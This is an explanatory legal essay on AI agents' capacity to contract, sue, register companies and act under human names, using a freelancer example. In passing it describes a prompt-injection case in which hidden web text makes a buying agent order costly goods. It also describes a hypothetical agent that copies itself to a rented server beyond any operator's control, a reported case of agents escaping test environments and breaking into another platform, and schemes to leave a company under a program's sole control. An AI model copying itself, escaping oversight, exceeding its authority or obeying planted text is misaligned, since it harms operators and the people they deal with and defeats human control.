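Anthropic once let an AI agent run a small shop in its office, and the agent sold some goods at a loss. Agents with larger budgets will make more expensive mistakes. When an employee ignores her employer's limits on what she can buy, the employer must still honour the contract if it had led the seller to believe she was allowed to make it. Otherwise, the seller can usually claim against the employee herself. The seller can't claim against an AI agent, so any dispute is only between the seller and the agent's operator.

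The result probably depends on how strange the deal looked to the other party. Say the logistics firm wanted 200 scanners and its agent ordered 2,000 at the normal price. The supplier can't see the firm's instructions and has no reason to doubt the order, so the firm will have to pay for all 2,000 unless the supplier agrees to take some back. If the agent instead agreed to pay $15,000 for each $150 scanner, the supplier should have realised that something was wrong. US courts can release a mistaken party when the other side had reason to know of the mistake, and article 8 of the UN model law would lead to a similar result.

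The firm might lose even then. US law does not release a party that took on the risk of the mistake, and the supplier could argue that anyone who lets an unsupervised agent spend its money has taken on that risk. The argument will be stronger if the firm knew that its agent made errors and set no spending limit.

Milder errors are harder to judge. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that sells a company's product for half its value. Customers often see half-price sales, so most could probably hold the company to the price. Desai and Riedl also mention a real business owner whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes.

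Outsiders can also make an agent exceed its instructions, for instance by hiding text on a web page that tells visiting agents to order the most expensive model. UNCITRAL's guide lists third-party interference as a cause of unexpected actions. A seller who planted the text could not rely on the resulting order, because it knew why the agent had placed it. An innocent seller would have a much better claim, and the firm would have to pursue whoever wrote the text.

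### When an agent has no identifiable operator

It matters whether an agent's operator is hidden or doesn't exist. If an anonymous person runs an agent that takes on work for clients, that person is still a party to the contracts. A client may never find out whom to sue, but it has a valid claim if the operator is identified.

An agent that copied itself to a rented server without anyone's instruction, and paid the bills from a cryptocurrency wallet, might have no operator. A court could try to attribute its actions to the person who launched the original, since deployment is one of the factors in UNCITRAL's guide. But that person may no longer control the copy or benefit from it. If the court finds nobody with a sufficient link to the agent, there is no contract, because only one side is a person. The E-SIGN Act doesn't help, because the agent's action isn't legally attributable to anyone.

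A client who paid such an agent in advance would have no contract claim if the work never arrived. An agent that delivered first would likewise have no claim if the client didn't pay. They could still trade by exchanging work and payment at the same moment, or in instalments small enough that neither minded losing one. That might be enough for selling data or computing power by the hour, but it would not support a months-long project like Maya's.

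Chopra and White's first four arrangements all rely on an operator, so they fail for an agent that has none. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes ownerless agents as the best candidates for legal personhood. It compares them to ships, which a court can seize to satisfy a claim even when it can't reach the owner.

### Secrecy and copyright in Maya's contract

An agent that did Maya's job could not itself make her promises about secrecy and the rights in the code, although its operator could.

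Secrecy is the easier one to replace. An agent may be better than Maya at keeping a secret, if its operator limits what it can send and deletes its files afterwards. But the firm also wants compensation if the data leaks, and only the operator can owe that. If the agent runs on another company's model, the firm's data will probably pass through that company's servers, so the operator needs a matching promise of secrecy from that company to keep its own.

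Copyright is more difficult, because the operator may have none to transfer. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an author must be human. Many of its reasons concerned legal status. Copyright initially belongs to the author, so the author must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and transferring it requires a signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

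Thaler also lost on patents. In 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Vidal*, which held that an inventor must be a natural person, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British patents later that year. Since 1988, British copyright law has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author when there is no human author. US copyright law has no equivalent to this rule, which resembles the attribution rule for contracts.

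*Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not rule out human ownership of software made with AI. Thaler named the machine as the sole author, so the court did not decide how much a human has to contribute. The US Copyright Office accepts claims to the parts that a person wrote or creatively arranged, but it concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts is generally not enough.

If an operator's agent wrote the whole stock-tracking system from a short description, US copyright may not cover the code. The operator's promise to transfer the rights would be valid, but the logistics firm would receive much less than it expected. It could still use the system, but it couldn't use copyright to stop a competitor who obtained the code from copying it. The same problem would arise if Maya signed the contract herself and let an agent do all the programming. A careful client would ask her how much of the code she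 wrote and rely on the secrecy clause to protect the rest.

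## Can an AI agent sue or be sued?

The logistics firm still owes Maya $6,000, and she can take it to court without a lawyer. An AI agent that had built the same system could not sue, because US law does not allow software to bring a case. The agent's operator could bring the claim instead, and would keep the money. Anyone who suffers a loss because of an agent has to sue a human being or a company.

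### Maya's small claim

Suppose the firm is in North Carolina. Anyone aged 18 or over can start a lawsuit there, according to Legal Aid of North Carolina's *A Guide to Small Claims Court* (2020). Claims of up to $10,000 can go to small claims court, although the limit varies by county, and people usually appear without a lawyer. Maya fills in a standard form, the North Carolina Administrative Office of the Courts' *Complaint for Money Owed* (2024), with both sides' names and addresses, the sum and the reason for the debt. She files it in the firm's home county and must make sure the firm receives a copy. Because the firm is a corporation, she must use its exact legal name. The state can give her that name and the name of the registered agent who receives the firm's legal papers, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Guide to Small Claims Court* (2025).

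At the hearing, Maya shows the contract, the message she used to deliver the system, and the unpaid invoice. If she wins, the court can make the firm pay.

An AI agent could do most of this paperwork, perhaps better than Maya. But the form has only two boxes for the plaintiff, "Individual" and "Corporation", and an agent is neither. The state could easily add a third box, but giving the agent the legal capacity to sue would be harder.

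Rule 17(b) in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021) determines which law governs the capacity to sue or be sued in federal courts. For a human suing on her own behalf, it is the law of her permanent home; for a corporation, the law under which its founders organised it; and for almost everyone else, the law of the state where the court sits. An AI agent has no permanent home and no founding law, so state law would apply, and no state gives software the capacity to sue. A claim as small as Maya's would normally go to a state court anyway.

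Judges can reject a case because a party lacks the legal capacity to sue or be sued, without deciding who was in the right. In a ruling published on FindLaw, a federal appeals court threw out a disability discrimination claim against a medical school because the school had no capacity of its own under state law. The court did not decide whether the school had discriminated. A medical school has staff, students and a budget, so being a recognisable, active organisation is not enough to give an entity legal capacity.

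A plaintiff also needs standing, which in federal court means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Maya's injury is the missing $6,000. An agent may have done $6,000 worth of work, but it had no right to the fee, so it has lost nothing a court could give back.

Then someone has to speak for the plaintiff. An individual may present her own case, but a company must normally appear through a licensed lawyer. The US Supreme Court restated that long-standing rule for federal courts in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), where it held that a council of prisoners couldn't sue without paying court fees because only human beings qualify for the fee waiver. Small claims courts often relax the rule about lawyers. In North Carolina, Maya's LLC could send an employee who knows the facts, according to the UNC School of Government (2021). An AI agent can't present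 its own case as an individual, and it can't hire a lawyer because it can't make the contract. Even a lawyer who worked for free would need a client whom the court recognised.

### What judges decided about whales and a monkey

Campaigners have sued in US courts in the names of animals, so judges there have dealt with non-human plaintiffs before. In the Ninth Circuit case *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), the sole plaintiff was all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins, which their self-appointed lawyer had named the Cetacean Community. The lawyer wanted the government to review the environmental effects of a naval sonar system that allegedly injured the animals and disrupted their feeding and mating.

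The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Constitution does not stop Congress from authorising a lawsuit in an animal's name. People already sue in the names of corporations, ships and infants, none of which can act in court as a competent adult can. But Congress had not authorised this lawsuit. The Endangered Species Act lets a "person" sue, and defines the term to include individuals, companies and public bodies but not animals. The lawyer also argued that the whales together formed an "association", which another statute counts as a person. The court found that there was no formal association, and that an association generally can't sue for its members unless they could sue themselves. A court would probably reject the same argument from a group of AI agents.

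The same court had earlier described an endangered Hawaiian bird as a plaintiff "in its own right". The judges in the whale case dismissed this as a rhetorical flourish. The Sierra Club and other human plaintiffs had sued alongside the bird, so the court had not needed to decide whether the bird could sue alone.

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered a macaque that had allegedly photographed itself with a wildlife photographer's unattended camera. The animal rights group PETA sued the photographer for infringing the monkey's copyright, claiming to be the monkey's "next friend", someone who sues for a child or for an adult who is mentally unable to. The judges thought their court had decided the whale case wrongly, but they had to follow it. They accepted that the monkey had standing under the Constitution, because the complaint alleged that he owned the pictures and had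 lost money. He lost because the Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue.

The judges also refused to treat PETA as a next friend. It had no special relationship with this monkey, and Congress had authorised next friends for people but not for animals. PETA had settled with the photographer, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect macaque habitat. The monkey was not a party to the settlement, and the judges accused PETA of using him as an "unwitting pawn". Anyone who sued on behalf of an AI would invite similar suspicion, particularly a company that had trained the AI to ask for the lawsuit.

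The two rulings are only indirect evidence about whether an AI agent could sue over an unpaid invoice. They interpret federal statutes, whereas a claim for a debt rests on state contract law, and a North Carolina court does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Still, in both cases the judges looked for express permission from the legislature and declined to supply it themselves. If other courts reason the same way, legal argument alone would not win AI agents the right to sue, but Congress or a state could grant it by passing an ordinary statute.

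### A $100 claim in an AI agent's name

VnExpress' *Moltbook* reported that a complaint dated 1 February 2026 in Orange County, North Carolina, apparently named an AI agent as the plaintiff against a human. The agent came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened four days earlier. The complaint alleged that the agent had contributed to a software project without pay, and demanded $100. A human representative filed it as the agent's next friend, according to Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa*. PETA had also tried to sue as the monkey's next friend.

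Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) called the lawsuit a stunt, because an agent has no legal personhood. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* records about $663,000 in trades on an online bet over whether such a lawsuit would happen by the end of February. The bet required only that the lawsuit be filed, not that a court recognise the agent as a person. Kenh14 described the outcome as unclear, and there seems to be no public report of a ruling. At most, the episode suggests that a person can file such a complaint.

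People who want an AI to have a public role can also sue in their own names. Victor Miller of Cheyenne sued after Wyoming officials refused to put his AI bot on the ballot for the US Senate. A federal judge dismissed his case on 22 September 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026).

### The operator can collect the debt

The client can't keep the $6,000 just because an agent did the work. Under Rule 17(a), the plaintiff should be the person whose right the lawsuit is about, and a person may sue on a contract made in their name. For an agent's freelance job, that person is the operator, who can file the same form as Maya, attend the hearing and collect the money.

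An operator may find the claim a little harder to prove. Maya can describe from memory what she built and when she delivered it, but an operator who left the agent to work alone may know only what is in the logs. The logs are probably enough to support an undisputed invoice, but they are a weaker basis for the claim if the client argues that the system never worked.

Facebook suspended the pages of Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, after its systems mistook his AI agent, Baby Mia, for a possible hacker. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*, the agent then sent more than 100 messages to politicians, regulators, lawyers and journalists, and helped prepare a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. Thomas is the plaintiff, and any damages would go to him.

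In England, a service called JustClaim lets a person's AI assistant prepare a small claim. The person must then read it, sign a statement that the facts are true, and pay. PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* reports that Garfield, a UK AI law firm, told the Financial Times it had processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000 for clients. Most of those cases settled before a ruling.

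In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), legal scholar Noam Kolt expects agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to carry out their tasks. In one example, an agent working for a startup buys market data and sues when the data never arrives. Kolt acknowledges that agents lack the personhood and standing to do this, and suggests they might get help from people through websites such as Rent-A-Human.

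That workaround is limited because a hired person can carry papers to a courthouse but can't sue over a debt that nobody owes her. She would have to be the buyer or take over the buyer's claim, and the agent has no claim to transfer. Kolt's startup doesn't need her, because its human founder or the company itself can sue while the agent drafts the complaint. Baby Mia has already used the law in roughly this way.

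The operator also decides whether to sue. It may forgive the $6,000 to keep the client's goodwill, or accept half and spend it on something else. The agent would have no legal complaint either way, whereas nobody can give up Maya's claim without her consent.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

Strangers can trust Maya with their servers partly because they can sue her. Suppose an AI agent doing her job leaves the logistics firm's customer database open to the internet, and the firm spends $50,000 dealing with the leak. Suing the agent would be pointless even if a court allowed it, because the agent owns nothing a court could take.

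The firm would normally sue the operator first, because the operator promised to keep the data confidential. The firm's customers have no contract with the operator, so they would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused their loss. They might also sue the company that developed the agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that under the federal hacking law it is a person, not an AI tool, who gains access to a computer. Masnick (2026) remarks in *Ninth Circuit* that the hard part is working out which person.

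Plaintiffs have been suing AI companies. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed lawyer for a woman who reopened a settled claim. Nippon put its legal costs at $300,000, according to Futurism. In November 2026, four campaign groups drafted a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes hundreds of agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and broke into another company's platform. The complaint repeatedly describes agents acting without human control, but every defendant is a company or a foundation.

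A company in that position might argue that the AI acted on its own, much as Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The state assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

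The section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault, so the operator isn't liable for everything its agent does. If the leak went to trial in California, the operator could argue that the firm's own staff had published the password, or that no reasonable operator would have expected the error. The second argument is close to the forbidden defense that the agent did it by itself, and judges will have to separate the two when a defendant means both.

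It makes sense to direct these claims at people and companies, because they have money to lose. Kolt discusses punishing agents directly by disabling them, confiscating their assets or deleting them. He doubts that this would reliably deter agents, because their motives may be quite unlike those of a person or a corporation. It may also be impossible for people to switch off an agent more capable than they are.

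### When the operator is missing or broke

A plaintiff needs the defendant's name and address to deliver the court papers. In North Carolina, a small claims magistrate can't normally hear a case unless at least one defendant lives in the county, according to the UNC School of Government (2026). If the operator is anonymous, a judge in a higher court can often let the case begin against a "John Doe", then order a hosting or payment company to reveal its customer's details. This can work if the operator paid with a traceable account, but it could easily cost more than $6,000.

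If an agent has no operator, the victim can try suing the developer. In California, the developer can't use the AI's autonomy as a defense, but the victim still has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. That would be difficult if strangers had downloaded an open model and altered it several times. A court might order a hosting company to shut down the agent's server, which would stop further harm but wouldn't compensate the victim. The victim might also be able to bring a claim against the agent's assets themselves, as courts allow against ships.

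Even when the operator can be identified, it may have no money, so the victim can win the case and collect nothing, as with a freelancer who has no savings. But Maya can't easily abandon her legal identity, whereas an operator may be a company that owns only a software subscription. Its owner can close it and start another. A client who wants protection has to arrange it before the work starts, by holding back payment, asking for proof of insurance or getting the owner's personal guarantee.

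## Can an AI agent register and run a company?

An AI agent can fill in the paperwork to register a company and run the business day to day, but it can't own the company, and the records nearly always have to name a human. A company is still the obvious workaround for an agent's lack of legal status, because a company is already a legal person and anyone with a few hundred dollars can create one online.

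Suppose Maya lets an agent run her LLC. The agent finds the logistics firm, negotiates the $18,000 contract and writes the code. The LLC is the party to the contract and can sue if the firm doesn't pay the last $6,000, so the firm may not notice any difference from dealing with Maya herself.

The agent has gained nothing of its own, though, because Maya owns the LLC. She can take out the money, replace the agent with a cheaper one or sell the business. Some legal scholars have therefore asked whether she could leave the company and let the agent keep running it. That depends on which official forms require a human name and what happens to an LLC when its last owner leaves.

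### Signing the papers

Delaware registers most large US companies, so its rules matter well beyond the state. Its corporation law lets any "person, partnership, association or corporation" form a corporation by signing and filing a certificate. For an LLC, an "authorized person" must sign. The signer doesn't have to own any of the business, and is often an employee of a filing service. Neither rule covers software acting for itself. But Maya can let an agent prepare and send the form, and the typed signature then counts as hers, just as an order from the logistics firm's purchasing agent counts as the firm's.

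The state does not ask the signer for a passport, so an agent could probably get a certificate accepted under an invented name, although the signer affirms under penalty of perjury that the contents are true. The registered company would then have no lawful owner, which would make it unreliable in court.

Every US company also needs a registered agent at a physical address in the state to receive its legal papers. An AI that can act only through a computer can't do this, but many firms do it for a small annual fee. Somebody has to hire one before the company exists, and the AI agent can't make that contract. Delaware requires each company to give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive messages.

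### The tax number

The requirement for a human is much clearer when the company applies for an employer identification number (EIN), which the US tax authority, the IRS, uses to identify a business. A company needs an EIN to hire staff, and banks usually ask for one. The applicant must name a "responsible party" who owns or controls the company and manages its money. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, this must be a person, not another company, unless the applicant is a government body.

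The responsible party must also have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. The IRS stopped companies from using their own EINs to obtain more, so a chain of companies can no longer get EINs without naming a human.

The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* describes the responsible party as the person who "can control, manage, or direct" the company and its funds. A nominee, who has only limited authority to act while the company is being set up, doesn't qualify. Neither does a stranger who lends a name but has no power over the bank account. If Maya owns the LLC and leaves every decision to software, she still qualifies, because she can overrule the software at any time.

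An LLC becomes a legal person once the state has filed its papers, whether or not it has a tax number. An LLC with one owner and no employees can often use the owner's number instead of getting its own, but that also requires an owner who has one.

### Human directors

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation to have at least one director, and every director must be a natural person. The corporation's founding certificate can give the board's powers to somebody else, but under section 141(a) they must still go to a "person or persons". Nevada also requires officers, such as the president and treasurer, to be natural persons.

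One human director is enough, and she could ask an AI agent for advice on every decision and always follow it. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts, but the statute describes those experts as persons. If the agent's advice led to disaster, the protection might not apply, and she might have to defend the decision as her own.

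An LLC doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, can run it themselves or appoint a manager. They set its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement, which can provide for almost any way of making decisions. An AI agent can't be a manager in Delaware, because the state's LLC law defines a manager as a person, but the agreement can require the manager to follow a program's output. Wyoming went further in 2021 with a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups run through code on a blockchain. A DAO can register there as an "algorithmically managed" LLC, provided that somebody can update the code. Most proposals for companies run by software use LLCs because of this flexibility.

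An ordinary company in Britain has no equivalent way to avoid having a human director. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The official note to the section adds that a company can be a director of another company but can't be its only director.

Since 18 November 2025, British directors have also had to prove their identity. Companies House, which keeps the register, will not register a company until its directors have done this. Anyone with significant control, such as a large shareholder, has another 14 days. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), about 90% of live companies had complied a year later. Most people use a government app or website, and the app took 2.4 minutes on average in the months before the rule began.

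Acting as a director without a verified identity is a crime, though the fines so far have been small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports that three directors were convicted in September 2026 and fined between £80 and £307. The largest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but let a fellow director keep acting without verifying hers.

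These checks make it hard to form a British company with no human in it. But they don't establish whether the human makes any decisions, and a verified director can routinely follow an agent's instructions.

### Who has to report the owners?

Delaware's register does not list the owners of an LLC. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to collect that information nationally. Most companies would have had to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which people owned or controlled them. Leddy recalls in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters hoped this would help expose the abuse of shell companies. A shell company is a registered company with little or no activity of its own that someone uses to hold contracts or assets in its name.

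US companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners. FinCEN exempted them provisionally in March 2025 and permanently in August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). It will also delete the information it had already collected about Americans. Foreign companies that register to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners. The permanent rule took effect on 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The law firm Butler Snow thinks the exemption for US companies may not last. The act is still in force, so a court or a later government could bring the duty back.

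For now, the main outside check on who is behind a small US company comes from its bank. Banks must identify and verify anyone who owns or controls 25% or more of a company that opens an account, according to *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, a guide by Meow, which sells business accounts. A company with nobody to name can be registered, but it will struggle to get an account.

### How to remove the last human

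Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed in 2014 that US law already allows an LLC with no human owner. His method has four steps:

1. A human being forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for it.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, within any limits that she writes in.
4. She withdraws, and the company has no members left.

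The LLC is the legal person at every stage, not the program, and the operating agreement turns the program's output into the company's decisions. Agreements can depend on outside events. A company could bind itself to sell grain whenever a published price passes a certain level, and this wouldn't make the price index a manager. In Bayern's scheme, the outside event is whatever the program decides. If all four steps work, the company can own property, make contracts and sue, and no human has the power to overrule the program or take the profits.

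The dispute is about the fourth step. The first three are fairly safe, because a member can agree to almost any way of running her own LLC and can change the agreement while she remains a member.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogs* (2018). He reviewed court rulings on legal personhood, New York's LLC law and the uniform LLC act that many states have copied, and concluded that a company without members would not last. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. It then has to stop trading, pay its debts and distribute whatever is left.

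Bayern answers that the operating agreement could say that the company continues without members, because the 90-day rule isn't on the uniform act's list of rules that an agreement can't change. That is a reasonable reading of the list, but the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members, including a sole member, so it is unclear whose agreement would keep the company in existence once the last member has gone.

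Delaware's statute is less favourable to Bayern's argument. It defines an LLC as having one or more members, and an LLC with no members dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days. The LLC's agreement can set a different period, and a drafter might choose a hundred years. But the period is a deadline for finding a new member, and a court would probably see a deadline that long as an attempt to avoid ever finding one.

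Scherer's reading has better support in the statutes, most clearly in Delaware and New York. No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that a human deliberately left under a program's control, so the question is still open, particularly in states that follow the uniform act.

Bayern's second method avoids the 90-day rule. A human forms two LLCs, both controlled by the same program, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, the other LLC, which is a legal person, so nothing triggers dissolution. Corporation law has long discouraged circular ownership by denying votes to shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule. In 2017 Bayern and five colleagues looked for similar openings in British, German and Swiss law.

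Even Scherer accepted that an AI system could effectively control an LLC and so have much of what legal personhood would give it. The circular version is the stronger of Bayern's two methods on the wording alone, but a judge might still refuse to accept it. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC that abuses its legal existence, and two companies that exist only to own each other would be an easy target once somebody noticed them.

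### What would happen to the company in practice?

Both methods also create problems with the LLC's paperwork. When Maya withdraws, she stops being its responsible party for tax. The LLC has 60 days to tell the IRS who has replaced her, but it could not truthfully name anyone. It would also fail to meet Delaware's requirement for a human contact, and the bank would eventually ask who owned the account.

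None of these failures would close the company at once. The registry doesn't count an LLC's members, and an AI agent could keep paying the annual tax and the registered agent's fee. A client who looked up the company could therefore find it listed as active long after it had legally dissolved.

The trouble would come with the first serious dispute. If the logistics firm owed the company $6,000 and the firm's lawyers discovered that the company's last member had left two years earlier, they could argue that the company had no right to sign a new contract after it dissolved. A dissolved LLC can usually still collect what it is owed while it winds up, so the firm might have to pay anyway. But someone would have to direct the lawsuit, and any money left at the end would belong to the members or their successors, not to the agent.

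### Two views of companies run by software

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, accepted Bayern's idea but thought it dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* argues that programs could lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, and that LLCs are only the easiest example. It says such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most. Police can arrest a smuggler's accountant or persuade her to testify, but they can't do either with a program. A program could also trade and build up wealth under a company's identity without anyone realising it was software.

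LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. A company can move its registration to another state or country quickly, and places that earn fees from registrations have a reason to keep their rules loose. US governments don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge.

The last of these arguments is still strong in the US, where FinCEN is deleting the records that might have helped rebut it. It is weaker in Britain now that directors have to pass an identity check. LoPucki's claim about crime is harder to assess. A criminal program would gain something from a valid company, but human criminals already use shell companies with a hired front person, and a program operating illegally could do the same. Whether Bayern is right about the fourth step would make little difference to what such a program could do.

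Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science* in 2023. They thought the legal system was readier for AI agents than most people believed. Putting an agent inside a company would give courts and regulators something to sue or penalise, which is better than a program with no legal identity. They also wanted researchers to train agents to follow the law and to build other agents to check their compliance.

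Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) restate the legal claim more cautiously, saying that nothing in the law of several states "clearly prevents" an agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay runs Norm Ai, an AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Their claim is easier to defend than the claim that an agent can own a company or that a company can have no owners. It is true of an LLC whose human member has handed over every decision, but not of a Delaware corporation, which must have a human director. The absence of a clear prohibition is also a weak basis for a business that expects to sign long contracts, which is one reason bills in Delaware and Argentina address AI-run companies directly.

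LoPucki, Gervais and Nay all expect that software could run a company under existing law, but they disagree about whether outsiders would be safer with the company or without it. A company with no money is little use to a client with a claim, so Gervais and Nay's argument for the company is strongest when the company has to hold assets or insurance, which ordinary LLC law does not require.

### Did an agent called Manfred form its own company?

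On 1 May 2026, a project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed its own company. The company is reportedly Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told the news site CoinDesk that as far as ClawBank knew, no AI agent had formed its own corporation before. ClawBank sells company formation, bank accounts and digital wallets for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the story.

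According to the announcement, Manfred filled in the IRS application, received an EIN within seconds, opened an insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), an article by a firm that sells blockchain services, adds that "no human signed the founding documents". Claw Times, an anonymous website, however, calls the process autonomous but describes it as legal "provided a human co-signs in the initial filing phase". Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the whole story as the developers' claim.

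None of these articles reproduces the state filing or the tax application, so they don't show who signed the forms or whose names appear on them. An LLC's state filing is a public record in Ohio, but its tax application is confidential.

Under the rules, Manfred can't be the responsible party on the IRS application. As BlockEden.xyz points out later in the same article, the form either named Conder or another person, or contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate. The bank must also have accepted somebody's identity documents. By far the most likely explanation is that a person supplied a name and a number and the agent filled in the forms. ClawBank seems to allow for this, since it has described the company as working within existing US rules on ownership and tax.

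If so, Claw Times is wrong that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself", because a member of an LLC has to be a legal person. The tax number identifies the company to the IRS and gives no rights to the software that applied for it. BlockEden.xyz also lists ownership reports to FinCEN among the company's legal problems, but US companies had been exempt from those reports for more than a year.

In July 2026 ClawBank announced a follow-up with Shodai, a company that makes software for agreements between people and AI agents. Two agents, each with its own company, had negotiated a contract for a logo, signed it electronically and linked it to a program that tracked whether each side had met its obligations. The news outlet Unchained quotes Conder as saying that the deal was not a scripted demonstration and that he had given the agents one goal: "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something".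 If both companies exist, the contract could well be valid, with the companies as its parties. But the sale is a weak test of whether the contract would hold up, because both agents were ClawBank's own and neither side had much reason to sue.

The AI agent Manfred apparently completed several official and commercial forms in sequence, which agents often failed to do a year or two earlier. This is evidence about how well agents handle paperwork, but it doesn't show that the law has accepted an agent as a company's founder.

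### Services that keep the human

Other firms offer much the same service. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes how a founder asked Anthropic's Claude to set up a Delaware LLC. Claude asked for the company's type, state, name and owner. The founder then completed an identity check on a phone, giving a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie to a separate verification company. Claude received only a code confirming that the check had succeeded. According to Meow, the identity check was the only step the founder did by hand.

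Forming a corporation requires a little more from the founder. In Meow's *Form Your C Corp in Claude*, the founder answered six questions, passed the identity check and signed an agreement to buy the company's shares. Claude then issued a payment card with a monthly limit of $5,000 and sent the first invoice to a friend who had agreed to receive it. The power to send bank transfers was off until the customer turned it on.

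Labasky's *Clawprint* offers Wyoming LLCs designed for agents to operate, for about $150 to set up and $10 a month. Each agent needs a human "sponsor" with a Social Security number, whom the service describes as the legal owner. An operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. The legal structure is conventional, but the site that hosts the tool has flagged it as suspicious, which is a reason to doubt its promises.

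These accounts all come from sellers, and they are useful mainly because they agree on which step the software couldn't do. The founder can leave the choice of state, the filing, the banking and the invoices to an agent, but a person has to pass the identity check and own the company. Manfred's company probably has the same structure, although it is described more dramatically.

### Owners who stop paying attention

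A founder who wanted to give an agent a company would be unwise to use Bayern's fourth step. It would be simpler to remain the member and take no further part in the business. The company would keep a valid owner, a truthful tax record and a bank account, and the agent could run it for years.

A shell company of this kind can sign contracts, employ people, rent servers and hold money under one name while the operator replaces the agent's underlying model every few months. It also protects the owner's other property, as Maya's LLC protects her house.

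The arrangement lasts only as long as the owner leaves the company alone. If she notices $400,000 in its bank account, she can take it, subject to the company's debts. If she goes bankrupt, her creditors can pursue her interest in the company. If she dies, that interest passes to her heirs, who may never have heard of the agent and may want to close the business. An agent could try to have the operating agreement written to make these outcomes harder, but it has no right to enforce the agreement because it isn't a party to it.

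Buying a ready-made company wouldn't solve the problem either. Some firms register companies in advance and sell them to customers who want one quickly, so the agent wouldn't have to file the registration papers. But the buyer has to be a legal person, and the company must still name a new responsible party to the IRS. The agent would need a human who really owned the company or one willing to pretend to own it.

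## How do agents act under someone else's name?

An AI agent that needs an account, a signature or a company has to use one that belongs to a human or an organisation. With an operator account, the account holder also directs the agent and benefits from its work. A nominee supplies only a name, a signature or a physical presence, and someone or something else makes the decisions.

If Maya lets an agent answer clients from her email address and bill them through her LLC, she is its operator. If she opens a bank account for an agent she doesn't direct, in return for $200 a month, she is a nominee. The bank may see the same name and Social Security number either way. Operator accounts are mostly lawful, and nearly every agent at work today uses one. Nominee arrangements can be lawful too, but they often depend on misleading somebody.

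### How an operator shares an account

The crudest way for Maya to give an agent access to her account is to share her password. The agent can then do anything she can, including change the password, and its actions appear to the website as hers. Many browser agents never handle the password because they work in a browser where the user has already logged in, but their clicks are still hard for the website to distinguish from the user's.

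Delegated access gives Maya more control. Many large online services support a standard called OAuth, which lets her log in on the service's own page and see what the agent's software wants to do, such as read her calendar. If she agrees, the service issues the software a token, a string of characters that allows only those actions and expires on a set date. She can cancel the token without changing her own login.

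A firm can also give an agent its own account, as the bank BNY does for its digital employees. The firm can then tell from its records which actions were the agent's.

| Method | Whose credentials the agent uses | Limits | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
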